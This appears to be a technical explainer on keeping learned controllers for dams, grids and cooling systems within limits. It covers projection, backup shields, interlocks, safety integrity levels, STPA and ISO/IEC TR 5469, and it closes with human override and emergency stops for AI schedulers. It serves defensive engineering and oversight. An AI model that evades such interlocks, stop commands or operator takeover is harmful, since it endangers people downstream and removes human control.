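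Projection lets the policy request anything and then moves the request to the permitted set, usually to the nearest point. Suppose a dam is releasing 60 cubic metres a second, its flow may change by at most 20 in an hour, and the policy requests 150. The permitted range is 40 to 80, so

release = min(max(150, 40), 80) = 80

Both methods guarantee that the command lies in the permitted set, whatever the policy has learned, as long as the set is right. The set can be hard to get right. For example, the power a pumped-storage plant can deliver depends on the height of the water, which changes during the hour. Park and colleagues therefore simulate each hour and shrink the commitment until the plant can deliver nearly all of it.

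The researchers compared this design with the penalty version on 48 days of synthetic prices that neither had trained on, using three training runs of each. With masks and projection, the median amount of undeliverable power fell from 74 to zero and average earnings rose from $4,270 to $7,583 a day. A stricter limit can't raise the best possible revenue, so the gain must come from better learning. Good plans were probably easier to find once the policy could no longer make offers that the plant couldn't meet. The best plan they could find with perfect knowledge of future prices earned $12,334.

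With projection, requests for 80 and 150 can produce the same release and the same reward, so training doesn't discourage the policy from requesting impossible releases. The DamEnv simulator includes a clipping term that penalises the difference between the requested and actual release.

### Backup controllers

Masks and projection usually check one step at a time, so a series of permitted steps can lead to a state where every permitted action breaks a limit. Suppose the invented reservoir is full and releasing 60 cubic metres a second when the inflow jumps to 200. If the release can rise by only 20 cubic metres a second each hour, it takes seven hours to reach 200. In that time the reservoir gains 1.5 million cubic metres and rises 76 centimetres above its maximum level. The mistake was filling the reservoir, although the rules permitted each step towards filling it.

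A verified backup controller, often called a shield, prevents this. Engineers work backwards from the system's limits to find every state from which a simple, trusted controller can still keep the system within them. The learned policy runs freely inside that region, and the backup takes over at the edge. For a release of 60, the edge is 76 centimetres below the maximum level, and it is lower for smaller releases. This method can give the strongest guarantee of the five, but the policy can't use the storage above the edge. The guarantee also depends on the level sensor and the gate working, and on the inflow not exceeding 200. If the inflow reaches 250, the reservoir needs 146 centimetres of room.

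Park and colleagues use a backup to bring their plant's storage to the level its contract requires at midnight. The backup always runs for the last hour, and it takes over earlier, up to six hours before midnight, if reaching the target would need more than 90 per cent of the plant's capacity. On all but two or three of 144 simulated days, storage ended within half a percentage point of the target. These are good results, but simulation gives less assurance than a proof.

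Kwon and colleagues keep the conventional controller in charge all the time. It moves the pump's gate to deliver the agreed power, and a learned policy adjusts only the rotor speed, by at most 4 hertz either way. They tested the design on simulated hours of normal and of stressful demand:

| Controller | Delivery error, normal (MW) | Wear index, normal | Delivery error, stress (MW) | Wear index, stress |
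|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional, fixed speed | 0.19 | 0.0134 | 1.16 | 0.0156 |
| Model predictive control | 0.62 | 0.0060 | 1.30 | 0.0120 |
| Conventional plus learned speed | 0.30 | 0.0036 | 1.18 | 0.0068 |

The learned layer reduced the wear index by 73 per cent in normal operation and 56 per cent under stress. In a second set of tests in the same paper, the advantage was only about 20 per cent in normal operation and 40 to 49 per cent under stress, so its size is uncertain. The index combines inefficient running with changes in power and gate position, and does not measure worn parts. The comparison with model predictive control is also less impressive than it looks, because although that controller knew the simulator's equations, it planned only 45 seconds ahead for a five-minute target and tried only 17 gate positions and 9 speeds.

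Bounding the learned command is still sound, because an engineer can test the conventional controller against the largest speed change the policy could command. But the design doesn't bound the delivery error, which depends on the whole system and was more than 1 megawatt under stress with or without the learned layer.

### Rivers with several dams

Waddington's tool shows how far a policy can fall short when its reward is the main thing meant to keep it within limits. Mercury's stations on the Waikato produce about a tenth of New Zealand's electricity. Human controllers divide the required output among the stations, sometimes every five minutes, and the tool would recommend less wasteful divisions. There are billions of possible divisions, so the tool was trained on a small representative set and then searched for improvements near its latest choice.

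In 200 test runs of up to a week, the best version of the tool breached an operating limit in 34 per cent. The human controllers had breached none in the historical data. If the risk is constant over time, the tool would breach a limit about once every 17 days. Of the failures, 87 per cent happened at two stations with small lakes, where an error soon pushes the level past its limit. In 18 per cent of the runs, the tool beat the historical efficiency without any breach. Comparing efficiency is difficult, however, because the historical figures include water that operators spilled when Lake Taupō, at the head of the river, was too full, and the simulator leaves out such floods. Waddington designed the tool to advise people, and these results would not support giving it more authority. An obvious next step would be to add projection or a backup for the two small lakes.

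On the Nile, the difficulty is choosing among goals. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Water Management* (Osika, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2025) simulates monthly releases from four dams in Ethiopia, Sudan and Egypt over 20 years. The simulation separately scores irrigation shortages in Egypt, irrigation shortages in Sudan, the water level at Egypt's High Aswan Dam and power from Ethiopia's new dam. Each method tested produces a set of policies that balance these goals differently, so governments could in principle choose among them.

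Osika and colleagues compare the sets by hypervolume, which measures how much of the range of possible outcomes a set matches or beats. The best of three reinforcement-learning methods reached 68 per cent of the hypervolume of a specialist water-management method. It found 41 distinct compromises on average, against 327 for the specialist method. However, the specialist method may have had more training. It ran 20,000 evaluations, and if each covered the full 240 months, it used 24 times as many simulated months as the learning methods. The researchers say they chose both training lengths by watching when results stopped improving.

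This benchmark includes the interests of people downstream as goals, so a policy may accept losses for them in return for gains for someone else. None of the four goals covers floods, although Osika and colleagues mention that Sudan might benefit from better flood control.

Planning a reservoir's releases to avoid very high costs can make the river's flow less steady. Khojaste and colleagues also planned weekly releases for a reservoir based on New Zealand's Waitaki catchment, giving extra weight to the most expensive outcomes. At a given lake level, these cautious plans saved more water and burned more fuel. When the lake was high and the inflow large, a slightly different lake level could change the planned release a great deal. The researchers suspect a numerical problem. The model has no cost for changing the release, so nothing in it smooths out these jumps, which people on the river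 would experience as sudden changes in flow.

### Switching the transmission grid

Learned controllers of grid topology change how lines connect inside substations. At many substations, each line can attach to either of two metal bars. Splitting the lines between the bars redirects current and can relieve an overloaded line without paying any power plant to change its output. A substation with ten connections has 512 distinct arrangements, and ten such substations together have more than 10²⁶, far too many for an operator or a program to check one by one.

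RTE, the French transmission operator, has run competitions since 2019 in which programs manage a simulated grid in five-minute steps. Lines that stay overloaded for too long disconnect, and a run ends if the grid fails to supply a customer. *Action Set Based Policy Optimization for Safe Power Grid Management* (Zhou and colleagues, 2021) describes the program that won both parts of the 2020 competition. A learned policy proposes a short list of actions, and the program tests them in a simulation of the grid before choosing one. The check works much like a mask, but it covers only a short period ahead, so a switching action that passes can still leave the grid vulnerable to the next fault.

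Published work on learned topology control still appears to be limited to simulations and systems that advise operators. One obstacle to direct control is that the simulators usually leave out fast voltage changes and customers' own protection equipment, so a policy that keeps the grid running through thousands of simulated weeks may never have been tested on a fault like the repeated voltage dips in Virginia.

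### What the guarantees cover

A guarantee covers only the limits that somebody wrote down, and it holds only as far as the model used to check them is accurate. For example, Khojaste and colleagues capped unmet demand at 43.8 gigawatt-hours a year. When they simulated the resulting plan on 17 years of records, yearly unmet demand averaged 257 gigawatt-hours and exceeded the cap in every year but one, assuming both figures use the same unit, as their labels indicate. The plan did meet the cap in the optimisation model, but that model sorts demand into four levels and has probably smoothed away some of the extremes.

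The demand records behind that model ended in 2020. Without any cap, 43 per cent of unmet demand fell in the following three years. A more cautious plan, which gave extra weight to the worst tenth of costs, cut unmet demand in those three years by 91 per cent at almost the same cost. In the earlier years, the cautious plan cut unmet demand by 38 per cent and cost 14 per cent more. Three years is a small sample, but the results suggest that caution is most worthwhile when conditions differ from those in the data.

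In the reservoir simulator that Bo and colleagues use, water levels can't pass their limits, because the equations push them back whenever they reach one. In their chain of two reservoirs, 65 per cent of what the upper one releases flows into the lower one, but the water that the equations push out of a full upper reservoir disappears from the model. At a real dam it would go over the spillway and down the river. The paper's "hard constraint" fixes the slope of the network's estimate of future reward at the boundary, and doesn't restrict the water.

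The limits in these experiments mostly protect equipment and electricity supply:

| Experiment | Protects the plant | Protects the grid | Protects people outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kwon and colleagues, pumped storage | Yes: gate and rotor speed | Yes: agreed power in each block | No |
| Park and colleagues, pumped storage | Yes: output and storage | Yes: only deliverable sales | No |
| Osika and colleagues, Nile | No added limits | No added limits | Irrigation is a goal, not a limit |
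| Waddington, Waikato | Yes: lake levels | Yes: total output follows orders | Partly, through lake levels |
| Khojaste and colleagues, wind backup | Yes: speed of output changes | Yes: caps on shortages | Electricity customers |
| Khojaste and colleagues, reservoir | Yes: storage | Shortages carry a cost | No river users |
| Bo and colleagues, reservoirs | Yes, inside the model | No | No |
| RTE's competitions, topology | Yes: line loading | Yes | Customers, as a group |

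Even a limit on how fast output can change may not protect people on a river. The plant that Park and colleagues simulate is allowed to change its output by up to 50 megawatts in five minutes, so it can go from standstill to full power, with a flow of about 113 cubic metres a second, in ten minutes. This is harmless if the water enters a large lower reservoir, but on a river with people in it, the same limit would permit a dangerous surge. Projection could enforce a gentler limit just as reliably, but somebody has to specify that limit.

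### Learned cooling at Google, and what followed

In 2018 Google let a learned system run the cooling equipment in several of its data centres, an early case of such control in continuous industrial use. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had built an advisory version in 2016. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (2018) explains that operators found its recommendations too much work to carry out. In the 2018 version, neural networks took readings from thousands of sensors every five minutes and predicted how different actions would affect energy use. The program then chose the best action within safety limits. This was more like model predictive control with a learned model than a policy that maps readings straight to commands.

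DeepMind's program discarded actions when its predictions were too uncertain. The data centre's own control system checked each command against limits that the operators had set, and ordinary rules took over if the program failed. Operators could also turn off AI control at any time. DeepMind reported average energy savings of about 30 per cent after a few months.

Later savings in other buildings were smaller. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) reports energy savings of about 9 and 13 per cent from a learned controller tested at two working sites with the equipment maker Trane. In 2024 Meta reported that a policy trained in a simulator had cut the energy used by supply fans in its data centres by 20 per cent and water use by 4 per cent. K-water's treatment plants have since applied learned control to drinking water,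 where mistakes can affect the public directly.

Cooling is a relatively safe first use for these controllers, because temperatures change over minutes and most of what could be damaged belongs to the operator. The limits at Google protected the servers. But a data centre can often save electricity by evaporating more water, so a controller set up to reduce only energy use could take more water from a local river or aquifer while keeping every server at a safe temperature.

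## Protection that does not depend on the main controller

Projection and backup controllers can keep a learned policy within limits, but they often run on the same computer as the policy and read the same sensors. Safety engineers therefore add a protection layer, a separate device or program that blocks or stops dangerous actions regardless of the main controller's commands. A protection device is easier to test than the main controller, which does too many jobs and changes too often to be tested completely. The device has one job and may stay unchanged for years, and an engineer can test it by simulating the dangerous condition and checking that it acts.

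### Devices that stop a gate

An interlock blocks an action unless some condition holds. For example, it can keep power from a spillway gate's motor until a siren has sounded for ten minutes. If the limit switch that should cut the motor's power fails, a mechanical stop blocks the gate.

The gate's machinery can also limit its speed. Suppose each centimetre of opening at the invented reservoir adds 1 cubic metre a second to the release, and the gears can't move the gate faster than 1 centimetre a minute. The release then rises by at most 60 cubic metres a second in an hour, even if a faulty program commands a larger opening. The limit also slows the response to floods. If the inflow jumps from 60 to 200 cubic metres a second, the release takes 140 minutes to catch up, and the reservoir rises by 29 centimetres in the meantime.

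A gauge in the river detects a surge whatever its cause. If the gauge is 200 metres downstream of the dam, the surge travels at 3 metres a second, and the alarm waits 30 seconds to rule out a false reading, the siren sounds 97 seconds after the surge leaves the dam. Someone a kilometre downstream of the dam gets almost four minutes' warning, but someone 300 metres downstream gets three seconds. A switch on the gate that set off the siren as soon as the gate moved unexpectedly would give both people about a minute and a half more.

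*Assessing Cyber Risks in Hydropower Systems Through HAZOP and Bow-Tie Analysis* (Frempong-Kore, Sahay and colleagues, 2026) examines one spillway gate using a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a method for working out what happens if each signal is missing, too high, too low or wrong. It lists 18 such deviations and the usual safeguards against each. If the level sensor reads too low, the reservoir may overflow, and the safeguards include a separate high-level alarm. If the sensor reads too high, the gate opens unnecessarily, and the only safeguards listed are calibration and comparison with other measurements. The list includes downstream flow alarms only for a setpoint that is too low. A dam owner who followed the list exactly would protect the dam from a bad sensor better than they would protect the people downstream.

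### Sensors that vote

Engineers often install several sensors and have the equipment stop when a set number of them detect a dangerous condition. Suppose each sensor misses a dangerous condition 1 time in 100, gives a false alarm equally often, and fails independently of the others.

| Sensors needed to stop the gate | Misses a dangerous condition | Stops the gate needlessly |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor, no vote | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
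| Either of two | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 50 |
| Both of two | 1 in 50 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Any two of three | 1 in 3,400 | 1 in 3,400 |

Two out of three is a common choice because it does well on both counts. At Taum Sauk, somebody changed the backup probes from "either of two" to "both of two". With the figures in the table, that change makes a missed danger about 200 times as likely.

### Safety integrity levels

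IEC 61508 is the general international standard for electrical and electronic safety systems, and IEC 61511 adapts it for process industries such as chemicals. Both grade each safety function by a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4. For protection that seldom has to act, the level depends on how often the protection fails when needed. *SIL Calculations* (2024), a guide from an industry group called the 61508 Association, gives the range of failure rates for each level. For functions that act often or continuously, the level depends on dangerous failures per hour. The equipment maker PR electronics lists the ranges for both measures.

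| Level | Probability of failure when needed | Dangerous failures per hour, frequent or continuous use |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The figures cover random hardware failures. Programming errors don't occur at a measurable random rate, so the level also determines how strictly engineers must develop and check the software.

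The 61508 Association gives a worked example of a system that shuts off a pipeline when the pressure gets too high. It has three voting sensors, duplicated electronics and two valves, either of which can stop the flow. With yearly tests, the system fails 1 time in 777 when needed, which is within SIL 2. The valves account for about 81 per cent of the probability of failure and the electronics for less than 1 per cent, so better electronics would hardly help. The same is probably true of many spillway gates, which depend on motors, brakes and gears. The pipeline system's probability of failure rises to 1 in 295 when the calculation allows for more shared faults among the sensors and for yearly tests that miss some hidden faults, such as a valve that closes but leaks.

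### Exposures per year at one gate

Engineers combine such figures in a layer of protection analysis. They start with how often something goes wrong and multiply by the probability that each layer fails. For an invented gate:

dangerous openings begin once in 10 years: 0.1 a year
the interlock fails 1 time in 100: 0.01
people are in the channel 30 per cent of the time: 0.3

0.1 × 0.01 × 0.3 = 0.0003 exposures a year

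That is one exposure in about 3,300 years. The interlock is at the better end of SIL 1. If the owner's target were 0.0001 exposures a year, the interlock could fail at most 1 time in 300, which requires SIL 2. A system like the pipeline example would meet that target if it failed 1 time in 777, as in the first calculation, and narrowly miss it if it failed 1 time in 295.

The interlock's 1 in 100 chance of being out of order depends on how often it is tested. Suppose it develops a hidden fault once in 50 years on average. With yearly tests, a fault stays hidden for half a year on average, so the interlock is out of order 1 per cent of the time. If the owner tests it only every five years, this rises to about 5 per cent, and exposures rise to 0.0015 a year.

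The 30 per cent is an average over the whole year, but dangerous openings may be more likely when people are in the channel. Maintenance crews and anglers both tend to come in daylight, and the gate at Cleveland Dam opened during maintenance on an afternoon in salmon season. If people are in the channel during 60 per cent of dangerous openings, the number of exposures doubles.

### Failures that layers share

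Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if the layers fail independently. Suppose the interlock uses the same level sensor as the controller, and a false reading from that sensor causes one in ten of the dangerous openings. In those cases the interlock receives the same false reading and doesn't act:

0.1 × (0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 1) × 0.3 = 0.0033 exposures a year

This is eleven times the original figure. Replacing the interlock with one that fails only 1 time in 1,000 would reduce it by just 7 per cent, whereas a separate sensor would remove most of it. Shared software causes the same problem. If the controller and the interlock both use a routine that converts feet to metres wrongly, they make the same mistake at the same moment, even if they run on separate computers.

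Ballard and Lewin (2004), in *Reliability principles for spillway gates and bottom outlets*, show how much such common-cause failures reduce the benefit of duplicate equipment. If two independent channels each fail 1 time in 100, both fail together 1 time in 10,000. If 5 per cent of each channel's failures have a shared cause, both fail together about 6 times in 10,000. They consider 10 per cent realistic for a well-designed system, which raises the rate to about 11 times in 10,000. In the pipeline example, shared causes account for about 93 per cent of the voting sensors' failure probability.

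Ballard and Lewin found ordinary problems at dams that could disable both main and backup equipment. Duplicate power cables ran side by side, so a fire or lightning strike would probably damage both. Some gates had a main motor and a spare, but both used the same type of gearbox, which let in water. At one project, gearbox damage had led staff to reserve 4 of the 14 gates for emergencies. Owners can reduce the problem by using different types of sensor, separating the cables and servicing duplicate equipment at different times, so that one technician's mistake doesn't disable both sets.

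An attacker can also make several layers fail at once. Frempong-Kore and colleagues describe an intruder who feeds the controller a falsely low water level and suppresses the alarms, so that the gate stays shut while the reservoir rises. Duplicate sensors don't prevent this if they send their readings over the same network. In April 2025, according to the same study, hackers entered the controls of the Lake Risevatnet dam in Norway through a web page with a weak password. They released 7.2 million litres over four hours, only half a cubic metre a second, before operators noticed. Nobody was hurt. A limit switch wired directly to a gate's motor would still work even if an intruder had the password.

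### No gate position is always safe

A protection device also has to put the equipment into a safe state. For a turbine intake, the safe state is usually closed. At Sayano-Shushenskaya, the flooding would probably have been shorter if the intake gates had fallen shut under their own weight when the power failed.

Ballard and Lewin point out that a spillway gate has no position that is always safe, because it has to hold water back at some times and let it through at others. Suppose the top of the invented dam is 1.5 metres above the reservoir's normal level and a protection device closes the gate. In ordinary weather, with 60 cubic metres a second flowing in, the water takes 14 hours to reach the top. In a storm that brings 200, it takes about four hours. Water pouring over an earth dam can wash it away, and the resulting flood would be far larger than any release through the gate.

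The closed gate is therefore safe only for a limited time, which depends on the weather. One reasonable design stops a runaway gate where it is, raises an alarm, and lets the gate open again slowly if a second, independent sensor shows water near the top of the dam. Stopping the gate doesn't remove the surge already in the river, but closing it quickly could strand fish. If the dam has a fixed overflow, which lets water out at a set height without moving parts, the gate can fail closed with much less risk to the dam.

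Even a simple limit switch involves this choice. One kind of failure can let the gate travel too far and damage itself, while the other stops it from moving at all, possibly during a flood. Ballard and Lewin prefer duplicate switches arranged so that no single failure causes either problem. Their second choice is an emergency override, which leaves the decision to a person under pressure.

Power plants face a similar conflict. Disconnecting a generator protects it but harms the rest of the grid, as happened in Spain in 2025. Longer delays before disconnecting and wider limits help the grid, as the nine-minute delay did in Texas in 2021, but they put more stress on the owner's generator. Engineers should therefore base these settings on what the generator can withstand, rather than on what stresses it least.

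### STPA for one gate

A layer calculation covers only the dangers somebody has already thought of. Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) is a method for finding others. It treats accidents as failures of control, which can happen even when every component works. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) sets out four steps, applied here to the gate at the invented reservoir.

The analysts first list the losses they want to prevent. For this gate, they might choose death or injury in the river, failure of the dam and loss of the summer water supply. Then they identify hazards, which are conditions of the system that lead to a loss in the worst circumstances. Two examples are "the river rises faster than people can leave it" and "the reservoir rises above its maximum level". An angler standing on the gravel bank doesn't count as a hazard, because the dam's designers can't control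 where people stand. Finally, the analysts reverse each hazard to get a constraint, such as "the river must not rise faster than people can leave it".

The second step is to diagram who or what controls the gate and what information comes back. The operator sends a setpoint to the controller, which sends commands to the motor, and the level sensor reports the result. If the analyst includes people in the river, the diagram also shows that they may hear a siren but that no information about them goes back to the operator or the controller.

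In the third step, the analysts take each command and ask how it could be unsafe. Pavlovic and Simonovic (2016), in *Automated Control Flaw Generation Procedure*, who applied STPA to Cheakamus Dam in British Columbia, describe four ways. For the command "open the gate", they could look like this:

| Way the command is unsafe | Danger to the river | Danger to the dam |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | None | The gate stays shut in a storm |
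| Given when it shouldn't be | The gate opens in dry weather with people below | None |
| Too early, too late or in the wrong order | The gate opens before the siren sounds | The gate opens after the reservoir is full |
| Stopped too soon or continued too long | The gate opens further than planned | The gate stops before it releases enough water |

The fourth step is to find causes. A controller might open the gate in dry weather because its level sensor reads too high, an operator enters a much lower setpoint, or a technician loads a new program while the motor has power. Thomas (2023) gives the example of a spacecraft whose legs vibrated as they unfolded. A sensor registered this as touchdown, the computer switched off the engines in mid-air, and the craft crashed. The gate can also move too far even when the controller gives the right command.

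Each cause then leads to a requirement:

- A change of setpoint may not raise the release by more than 20 cubic metres a second in an hour.
- The gate may open widely only if a second type of level sensor also shows high water.
- Staff must disconnect the motor before changing the program.
- The gate may not start opening until the siren has sounded for ten minutes.

These requirements need exceptions for floods, because the limit of 20 would let a full reservoir rise far above its maximum level in a large storm. The analysts have to check whether each requirement that protects the river could endanger the dam, and whether each one that protects the dam could endanger the river.

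### How STPA can still miss people downstream

People downstream enter the analysis in its first step, when the stakeholders list the losses. The *STPA Handbook* gives users, producers, customers and operators as examples of stakeholders, and an angler downstream fits none of these categories. The handbook's sample losses do include injury to people and environmental damage, so a careful team would probably include the river. But if nobody at the meeting mentions a loss, the analysis won't cover it. *The Safety Critical Systems Handbook* describes a meeting of "interested parties" to assess the flood gate controls of a hydroelectric dam. The chapter's keywords include both overtopping and water surge, so that group seems to have considered the river as well as the dam.

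The analysts can also miss dangers to people because of the outcomes they choose to study. Pavlovic and Simonovic wrote a program that simulates how a reservoir responds to different combinations of gate, sensor and inflow states. Their results list the combinations that cause uncontrolled spills over the crest or water over the top of the dam. A gate that opens by mistake on a dry afternoon causes neither, because it lowers the reservoir. To find the danger to people downstream, the simulation would need to include the river's rate of rise as an outcome.

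### AI inside and outside the safety function

The main international guidance on AI in safety systems is ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from 2024, which India has adopted word for word as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024). It describes methods and risks but sets no binding requirements. It notes that mature safety standards don't cover AI and that some forbid it. The report sorts AI by its role, and the roles translate to a dam roughly as follows:

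| Level | Role of the AI | Possible example at a dam |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Can make the safety function's decisions | Decides when to cut power to the gate motor |
| A2 | Works inside the safety system without deciding | Checks the interlock's sensors for faults |
| B1, B2 | Helps engineers develop the safety system | Helps write or test the interlock's program |
| C | Is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly | Runs the gate, so it changes how often the interlock must act |
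| D | Is outside and separated well enough to have no effect | Sorts inspection photographs on an isolated computer |

It also divides the technology into three classes. Engineers can develop and check class I with existing safety standards. Class II needs extra methods, and for class III no adequate methods were known in 2024. Deep neural networks are likely to be in class II or III.

A learned policy that runs a gate behind a conventional interlock is probably at level C, though it looks cautious, because the policy affects how often the interlock has to act. If the policy attempts a dangerous opening once a year instead of once in ten years, the same interlock allows 0.003 exposures a year instead of 0.0003. For class III technology, the report offers no accepted method at level C, and it allows a system to keep learning during operation only at level D.

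An owner could respond by designing the interlock as if the policy were always commanding the gate to open. Any interlock failure would then release water at once, so the hourly measure applies. To keep exposures at 0.0001 a year with people present 30 per cent of the time, the interlock could have at most 3.8 × 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures an hour, which requires SIL 3 instead of SIL 2. This calculation would no longer depend on the policy's quality, and the owner could arguably claim level D.

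The report suggests three ways to contain AI: a conventional backup, a supervisor that enforces limits, and several AI programs that vote. Voting is the least convincing of these for a gate, because networks trained on the same river records are likely to fail in the same unusual flood, which is a common-cause failure again. The report recommends different teams, data and sensors to reduce this, but all records of a river cover the same past events.

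Engineers are already using the scheme. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026) places an AI model at level D. The model shows operators where leaking gas is likely to spread, while a separate conventional system handles emergency shutdown. This division of work is sound, but operators who see a reassuring prediction could still wait for the automatic shutdown when they might have acted sooner.

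ISO/IEC TS 22440 will turn the guidance into requirements. Its first part covers AI within a safety function, conventional protection around AI, and AI used to develop safety functions, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body DIN. ISO/IEC records show that the part with worked examples was still a draft when comments closed in April 2026.

A third edition of IEC 61508 is further along. Voting on its first part closed on 13 November, according to IEC (2026), and the 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date. The second part adds requirements on common-cause failures. The draft scope in BSI's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* covers class I software, and class II only in combination with TS 22440. For class III, the only provision is that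 safety integrity levels can apply to the hardware that runs the software. A dam owner could therefore use this standard to show that the computer running a class III network is reliable, but not that the network itself makes safe decisions.

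## Human override: who can step in, and in how much time

An interlock protects only against the dangers its designers foresaw, so most plants also rely on a person who can block, replace or switch off an automatic action. That person may have only minutes before the river below a dam becomes dangerous, or seconds before a power grid collapses.

### Approval, veto, takeover and emergency stop

Human override takes four main forms. Under prior approval, the program proposes each action and carries it out only after a person agrees. Under supervision with a veto, the program acts unless a person objects. In a manual takeover, a person replaces the controller and operates the equipment. An emergency stop only halts the equipment.

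Approval and a veto differ most when nobody responds. If the operator has left the desk, an action that needs approval does not happen, but one subject only to a veto goes ahead. Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, recommend approval for decisions with serious consequences, such as reconnecting parts of a network after a failure, and a veto for steady operation. For crises, they want people to set the software's goals and limits.

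All four forms depend on the same time budget:

detect + understand + decide + act < time to harm

Detecting means noticing that something is happening, and understanding means working out what it is. Acting includes the time the equipment takes to respond.

### A river that rises within minutes

Suppose the gate at the invented reservoir opens 10 centimetres a minute and each centimetre adds 1 cubic metre a second to the release. If a fault drives the gate open, the flow rises from 60 to 90 cubic metres a second in three minutes and covers the gravel bank just below the dam. The table gives plausible times, in minutes, for four situations at this gate.

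| Form of override | Situation | Detect | Understand | Decide | Act | Total | Time to harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | The program asks to open the gate in a storm | 2 | 10 | 5 | 15 | 32 | 357 |
| Veto | The program announces an opening 7 minutes ahead | 1 | 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 5.5 | 10 |
| Takeover | A fault drives the gate open | 0.75 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 3.25 | 3 |
| Emergency stop | A fault drives the gate open | 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.25 | 3 |

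When the program needs an operator's approval to move the gate, the harm comes from waiting. The storm brings in 200 cubic metres a second while the dam still releases 60, so the water rises 1.5 metres to the top of the dam in about six hours. That gives the operator time to think for a quarter of an hour. But approval does not protect against a fault that moves the gate without a request from the program.

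The takeover comes 15 seconds too late. The emergency stop succeeds because the operator presses the button at the first alarm and works out the cause afterwards. The river also rose within minutes at Cleveland Dam, so only a response this fast could have helped there.

Distance from the dam gives more time to warn people, but no more time to stop the gate. If the gravel bank is a kilometre downstream and the water travels at 3 metres a second, the flood takes five and a half minutes to arrive, but closing the gate during that time does not stop the water already released. A slower gate helps much more. If its gears limit it to 1 centimetre a minute, the flow takes 30 minutes to reach 90, and even an operator who is slow to take over can stop the gate in time.

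The times in such a budget should come from tests. An owner can time its operators in a simulator, including at the end of a night shift and while they are handling other alarms.

### A grid disturbance that unfolds in seconds

On 28 April 2025, 24 seconds passed between the first large loss of generation in Spain and the opening of the alternating-current lines to France. In that time, an operator would have had to notice the alarms, recognise that high voltage was disconnecting one generator after another, choose which reactors to connect, and connect them. In Virginia in 2024, operators had 16 seconds between the first voltage dip and the third dip, which made the data centres disconnect. Sharma and Pursiainen accept that balancing within milliseconds must run without people, provided the design makes it safe.

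People can still intervene before and after such events. In Texas in 2021, the nine-minute delay on the generators' relays gave operators time to order utilities to cut demand, though whoever chose that delay probably didn't think of it as an override.

Overloaded lines often leave operators more time to step in, but a quick response still matters. *Reliability Analysis of Electric Power Systems Using an Object-oriented Hybrid Modeling Approach* (2012) simulated a grid carrying 37 per cent more load than its base level. When the operators' response time doubled from 15 to 30 minutes, the energy that customers went without because the grid split apart rose by about 26 per cent. This is one model of one grid, but it suggests that slow intervention makes outages worse even when nothing collapses within seconds.

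### What a working takeover needs

A takeover button is useful only if the operator is allowed to press it without asking anyone. If stopping a turbine costs $10,000 an hour and the operator has to justify every stop to a manager, many operators will use up the time they have to step in by waiting for more evidence. A written rule listing the conditions for stopping removes much of this hesitation, but the staff at Taum Sauk had no such rule.

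Operators also need measurements that don't come from the controller they are checking. The operator who stopped the last pump at Taum Sauk by hand relied on the same false water level as the controller. A river gauge, a camera or a second type of level sensor would let an operator find such an error. The display has to show these readings separately, because an average of a true reading and a false one can look plausible.

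If the communication line to a dam fails, operators in a distant control room cannot stop the gate, and someone at the dam has to operate it with local controls that bypass the network. Any estimate of the response time should include the time it takes that person to get there. A handwheel beside the gate is of little use against a three-minute surge if the nearest technician lives an hour away.

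Switching from automatic to manual control can itself abruptly change the flow. If the controller is releasing 80 cubic metres a second and the manual control is still set to 60 from its last use, the flow drops by 20 cubic metres a second as soon as the operator switches over, which could strand fish.

Switching back can be worse. The spillway rule multiplies the error added up over time by 18. If an operator takes over when the release matches the inflow and holds the level 10 centimetres above the setpoint for ten hours, the controller may go on adding up the error in the background:

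18 × 0.1 metres × 10 hours = 18 cubic metres a second

If the automatic control's output differs from the current release when the operator returns the gate to automatic, the release jumps by the difference. A switch to manual can cause a similar jump. Engineers prevent both with bumpless transfer, in which the inactive control follows the actual release so that its output matches the current flow at the moment of the change.

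Operators should also be able to take over one part of a system while the rest stays under automatic control. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025), from the European research project AI4REALNET, proposes that people should be able to fall back to lower levels of automation after a fault, with the finest possible control. At a dam with eight gates, this could mean taking one gate out of automatic control while the controller runs the other seven. The controller then needs a signal that it no longer commands that gate, or it may open the others to compensate.

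An emergency stop has to leave the equipment in a state the operator can predict, but that state may not be safe. A gate stopped while open keeps releasing water. A stopped pump lets the tank drain, and a sudden stop can send a pressure wave through the pipes. The operator should know beforehand what will stay open or closed and what to do next.

Stopping a program may also leave commands it has already issued waiting elsewhere. *A Water Utility's AI Stop Command Must Reach Every Pending Task* (Water Online, November 2026), a guest column by Gleb Tsipursky, makes this point for water utilities. At the invented reservoir, suppose a scheduling program sends the gate's own controller four hourly increases of 20 cubic metres a second, starting at 2 pm. The first raises the release from 60 to 80. At 2.30 the operator switches off the scheduling program. If the three remaining increases stay in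 the queue, the flow rises to 100 at 3 pm and covers the gravel bank, half an hour after everyone thought the system had stopped.

A complete stop therefore has to cancel the queue and confirm that it is empty. It should also prevent other programs from sending the same commands again. An expiry time on every command is a useful backup, because a command that lapses after five minutes can't move a gate an hour later, even if the cancellation never arrives.

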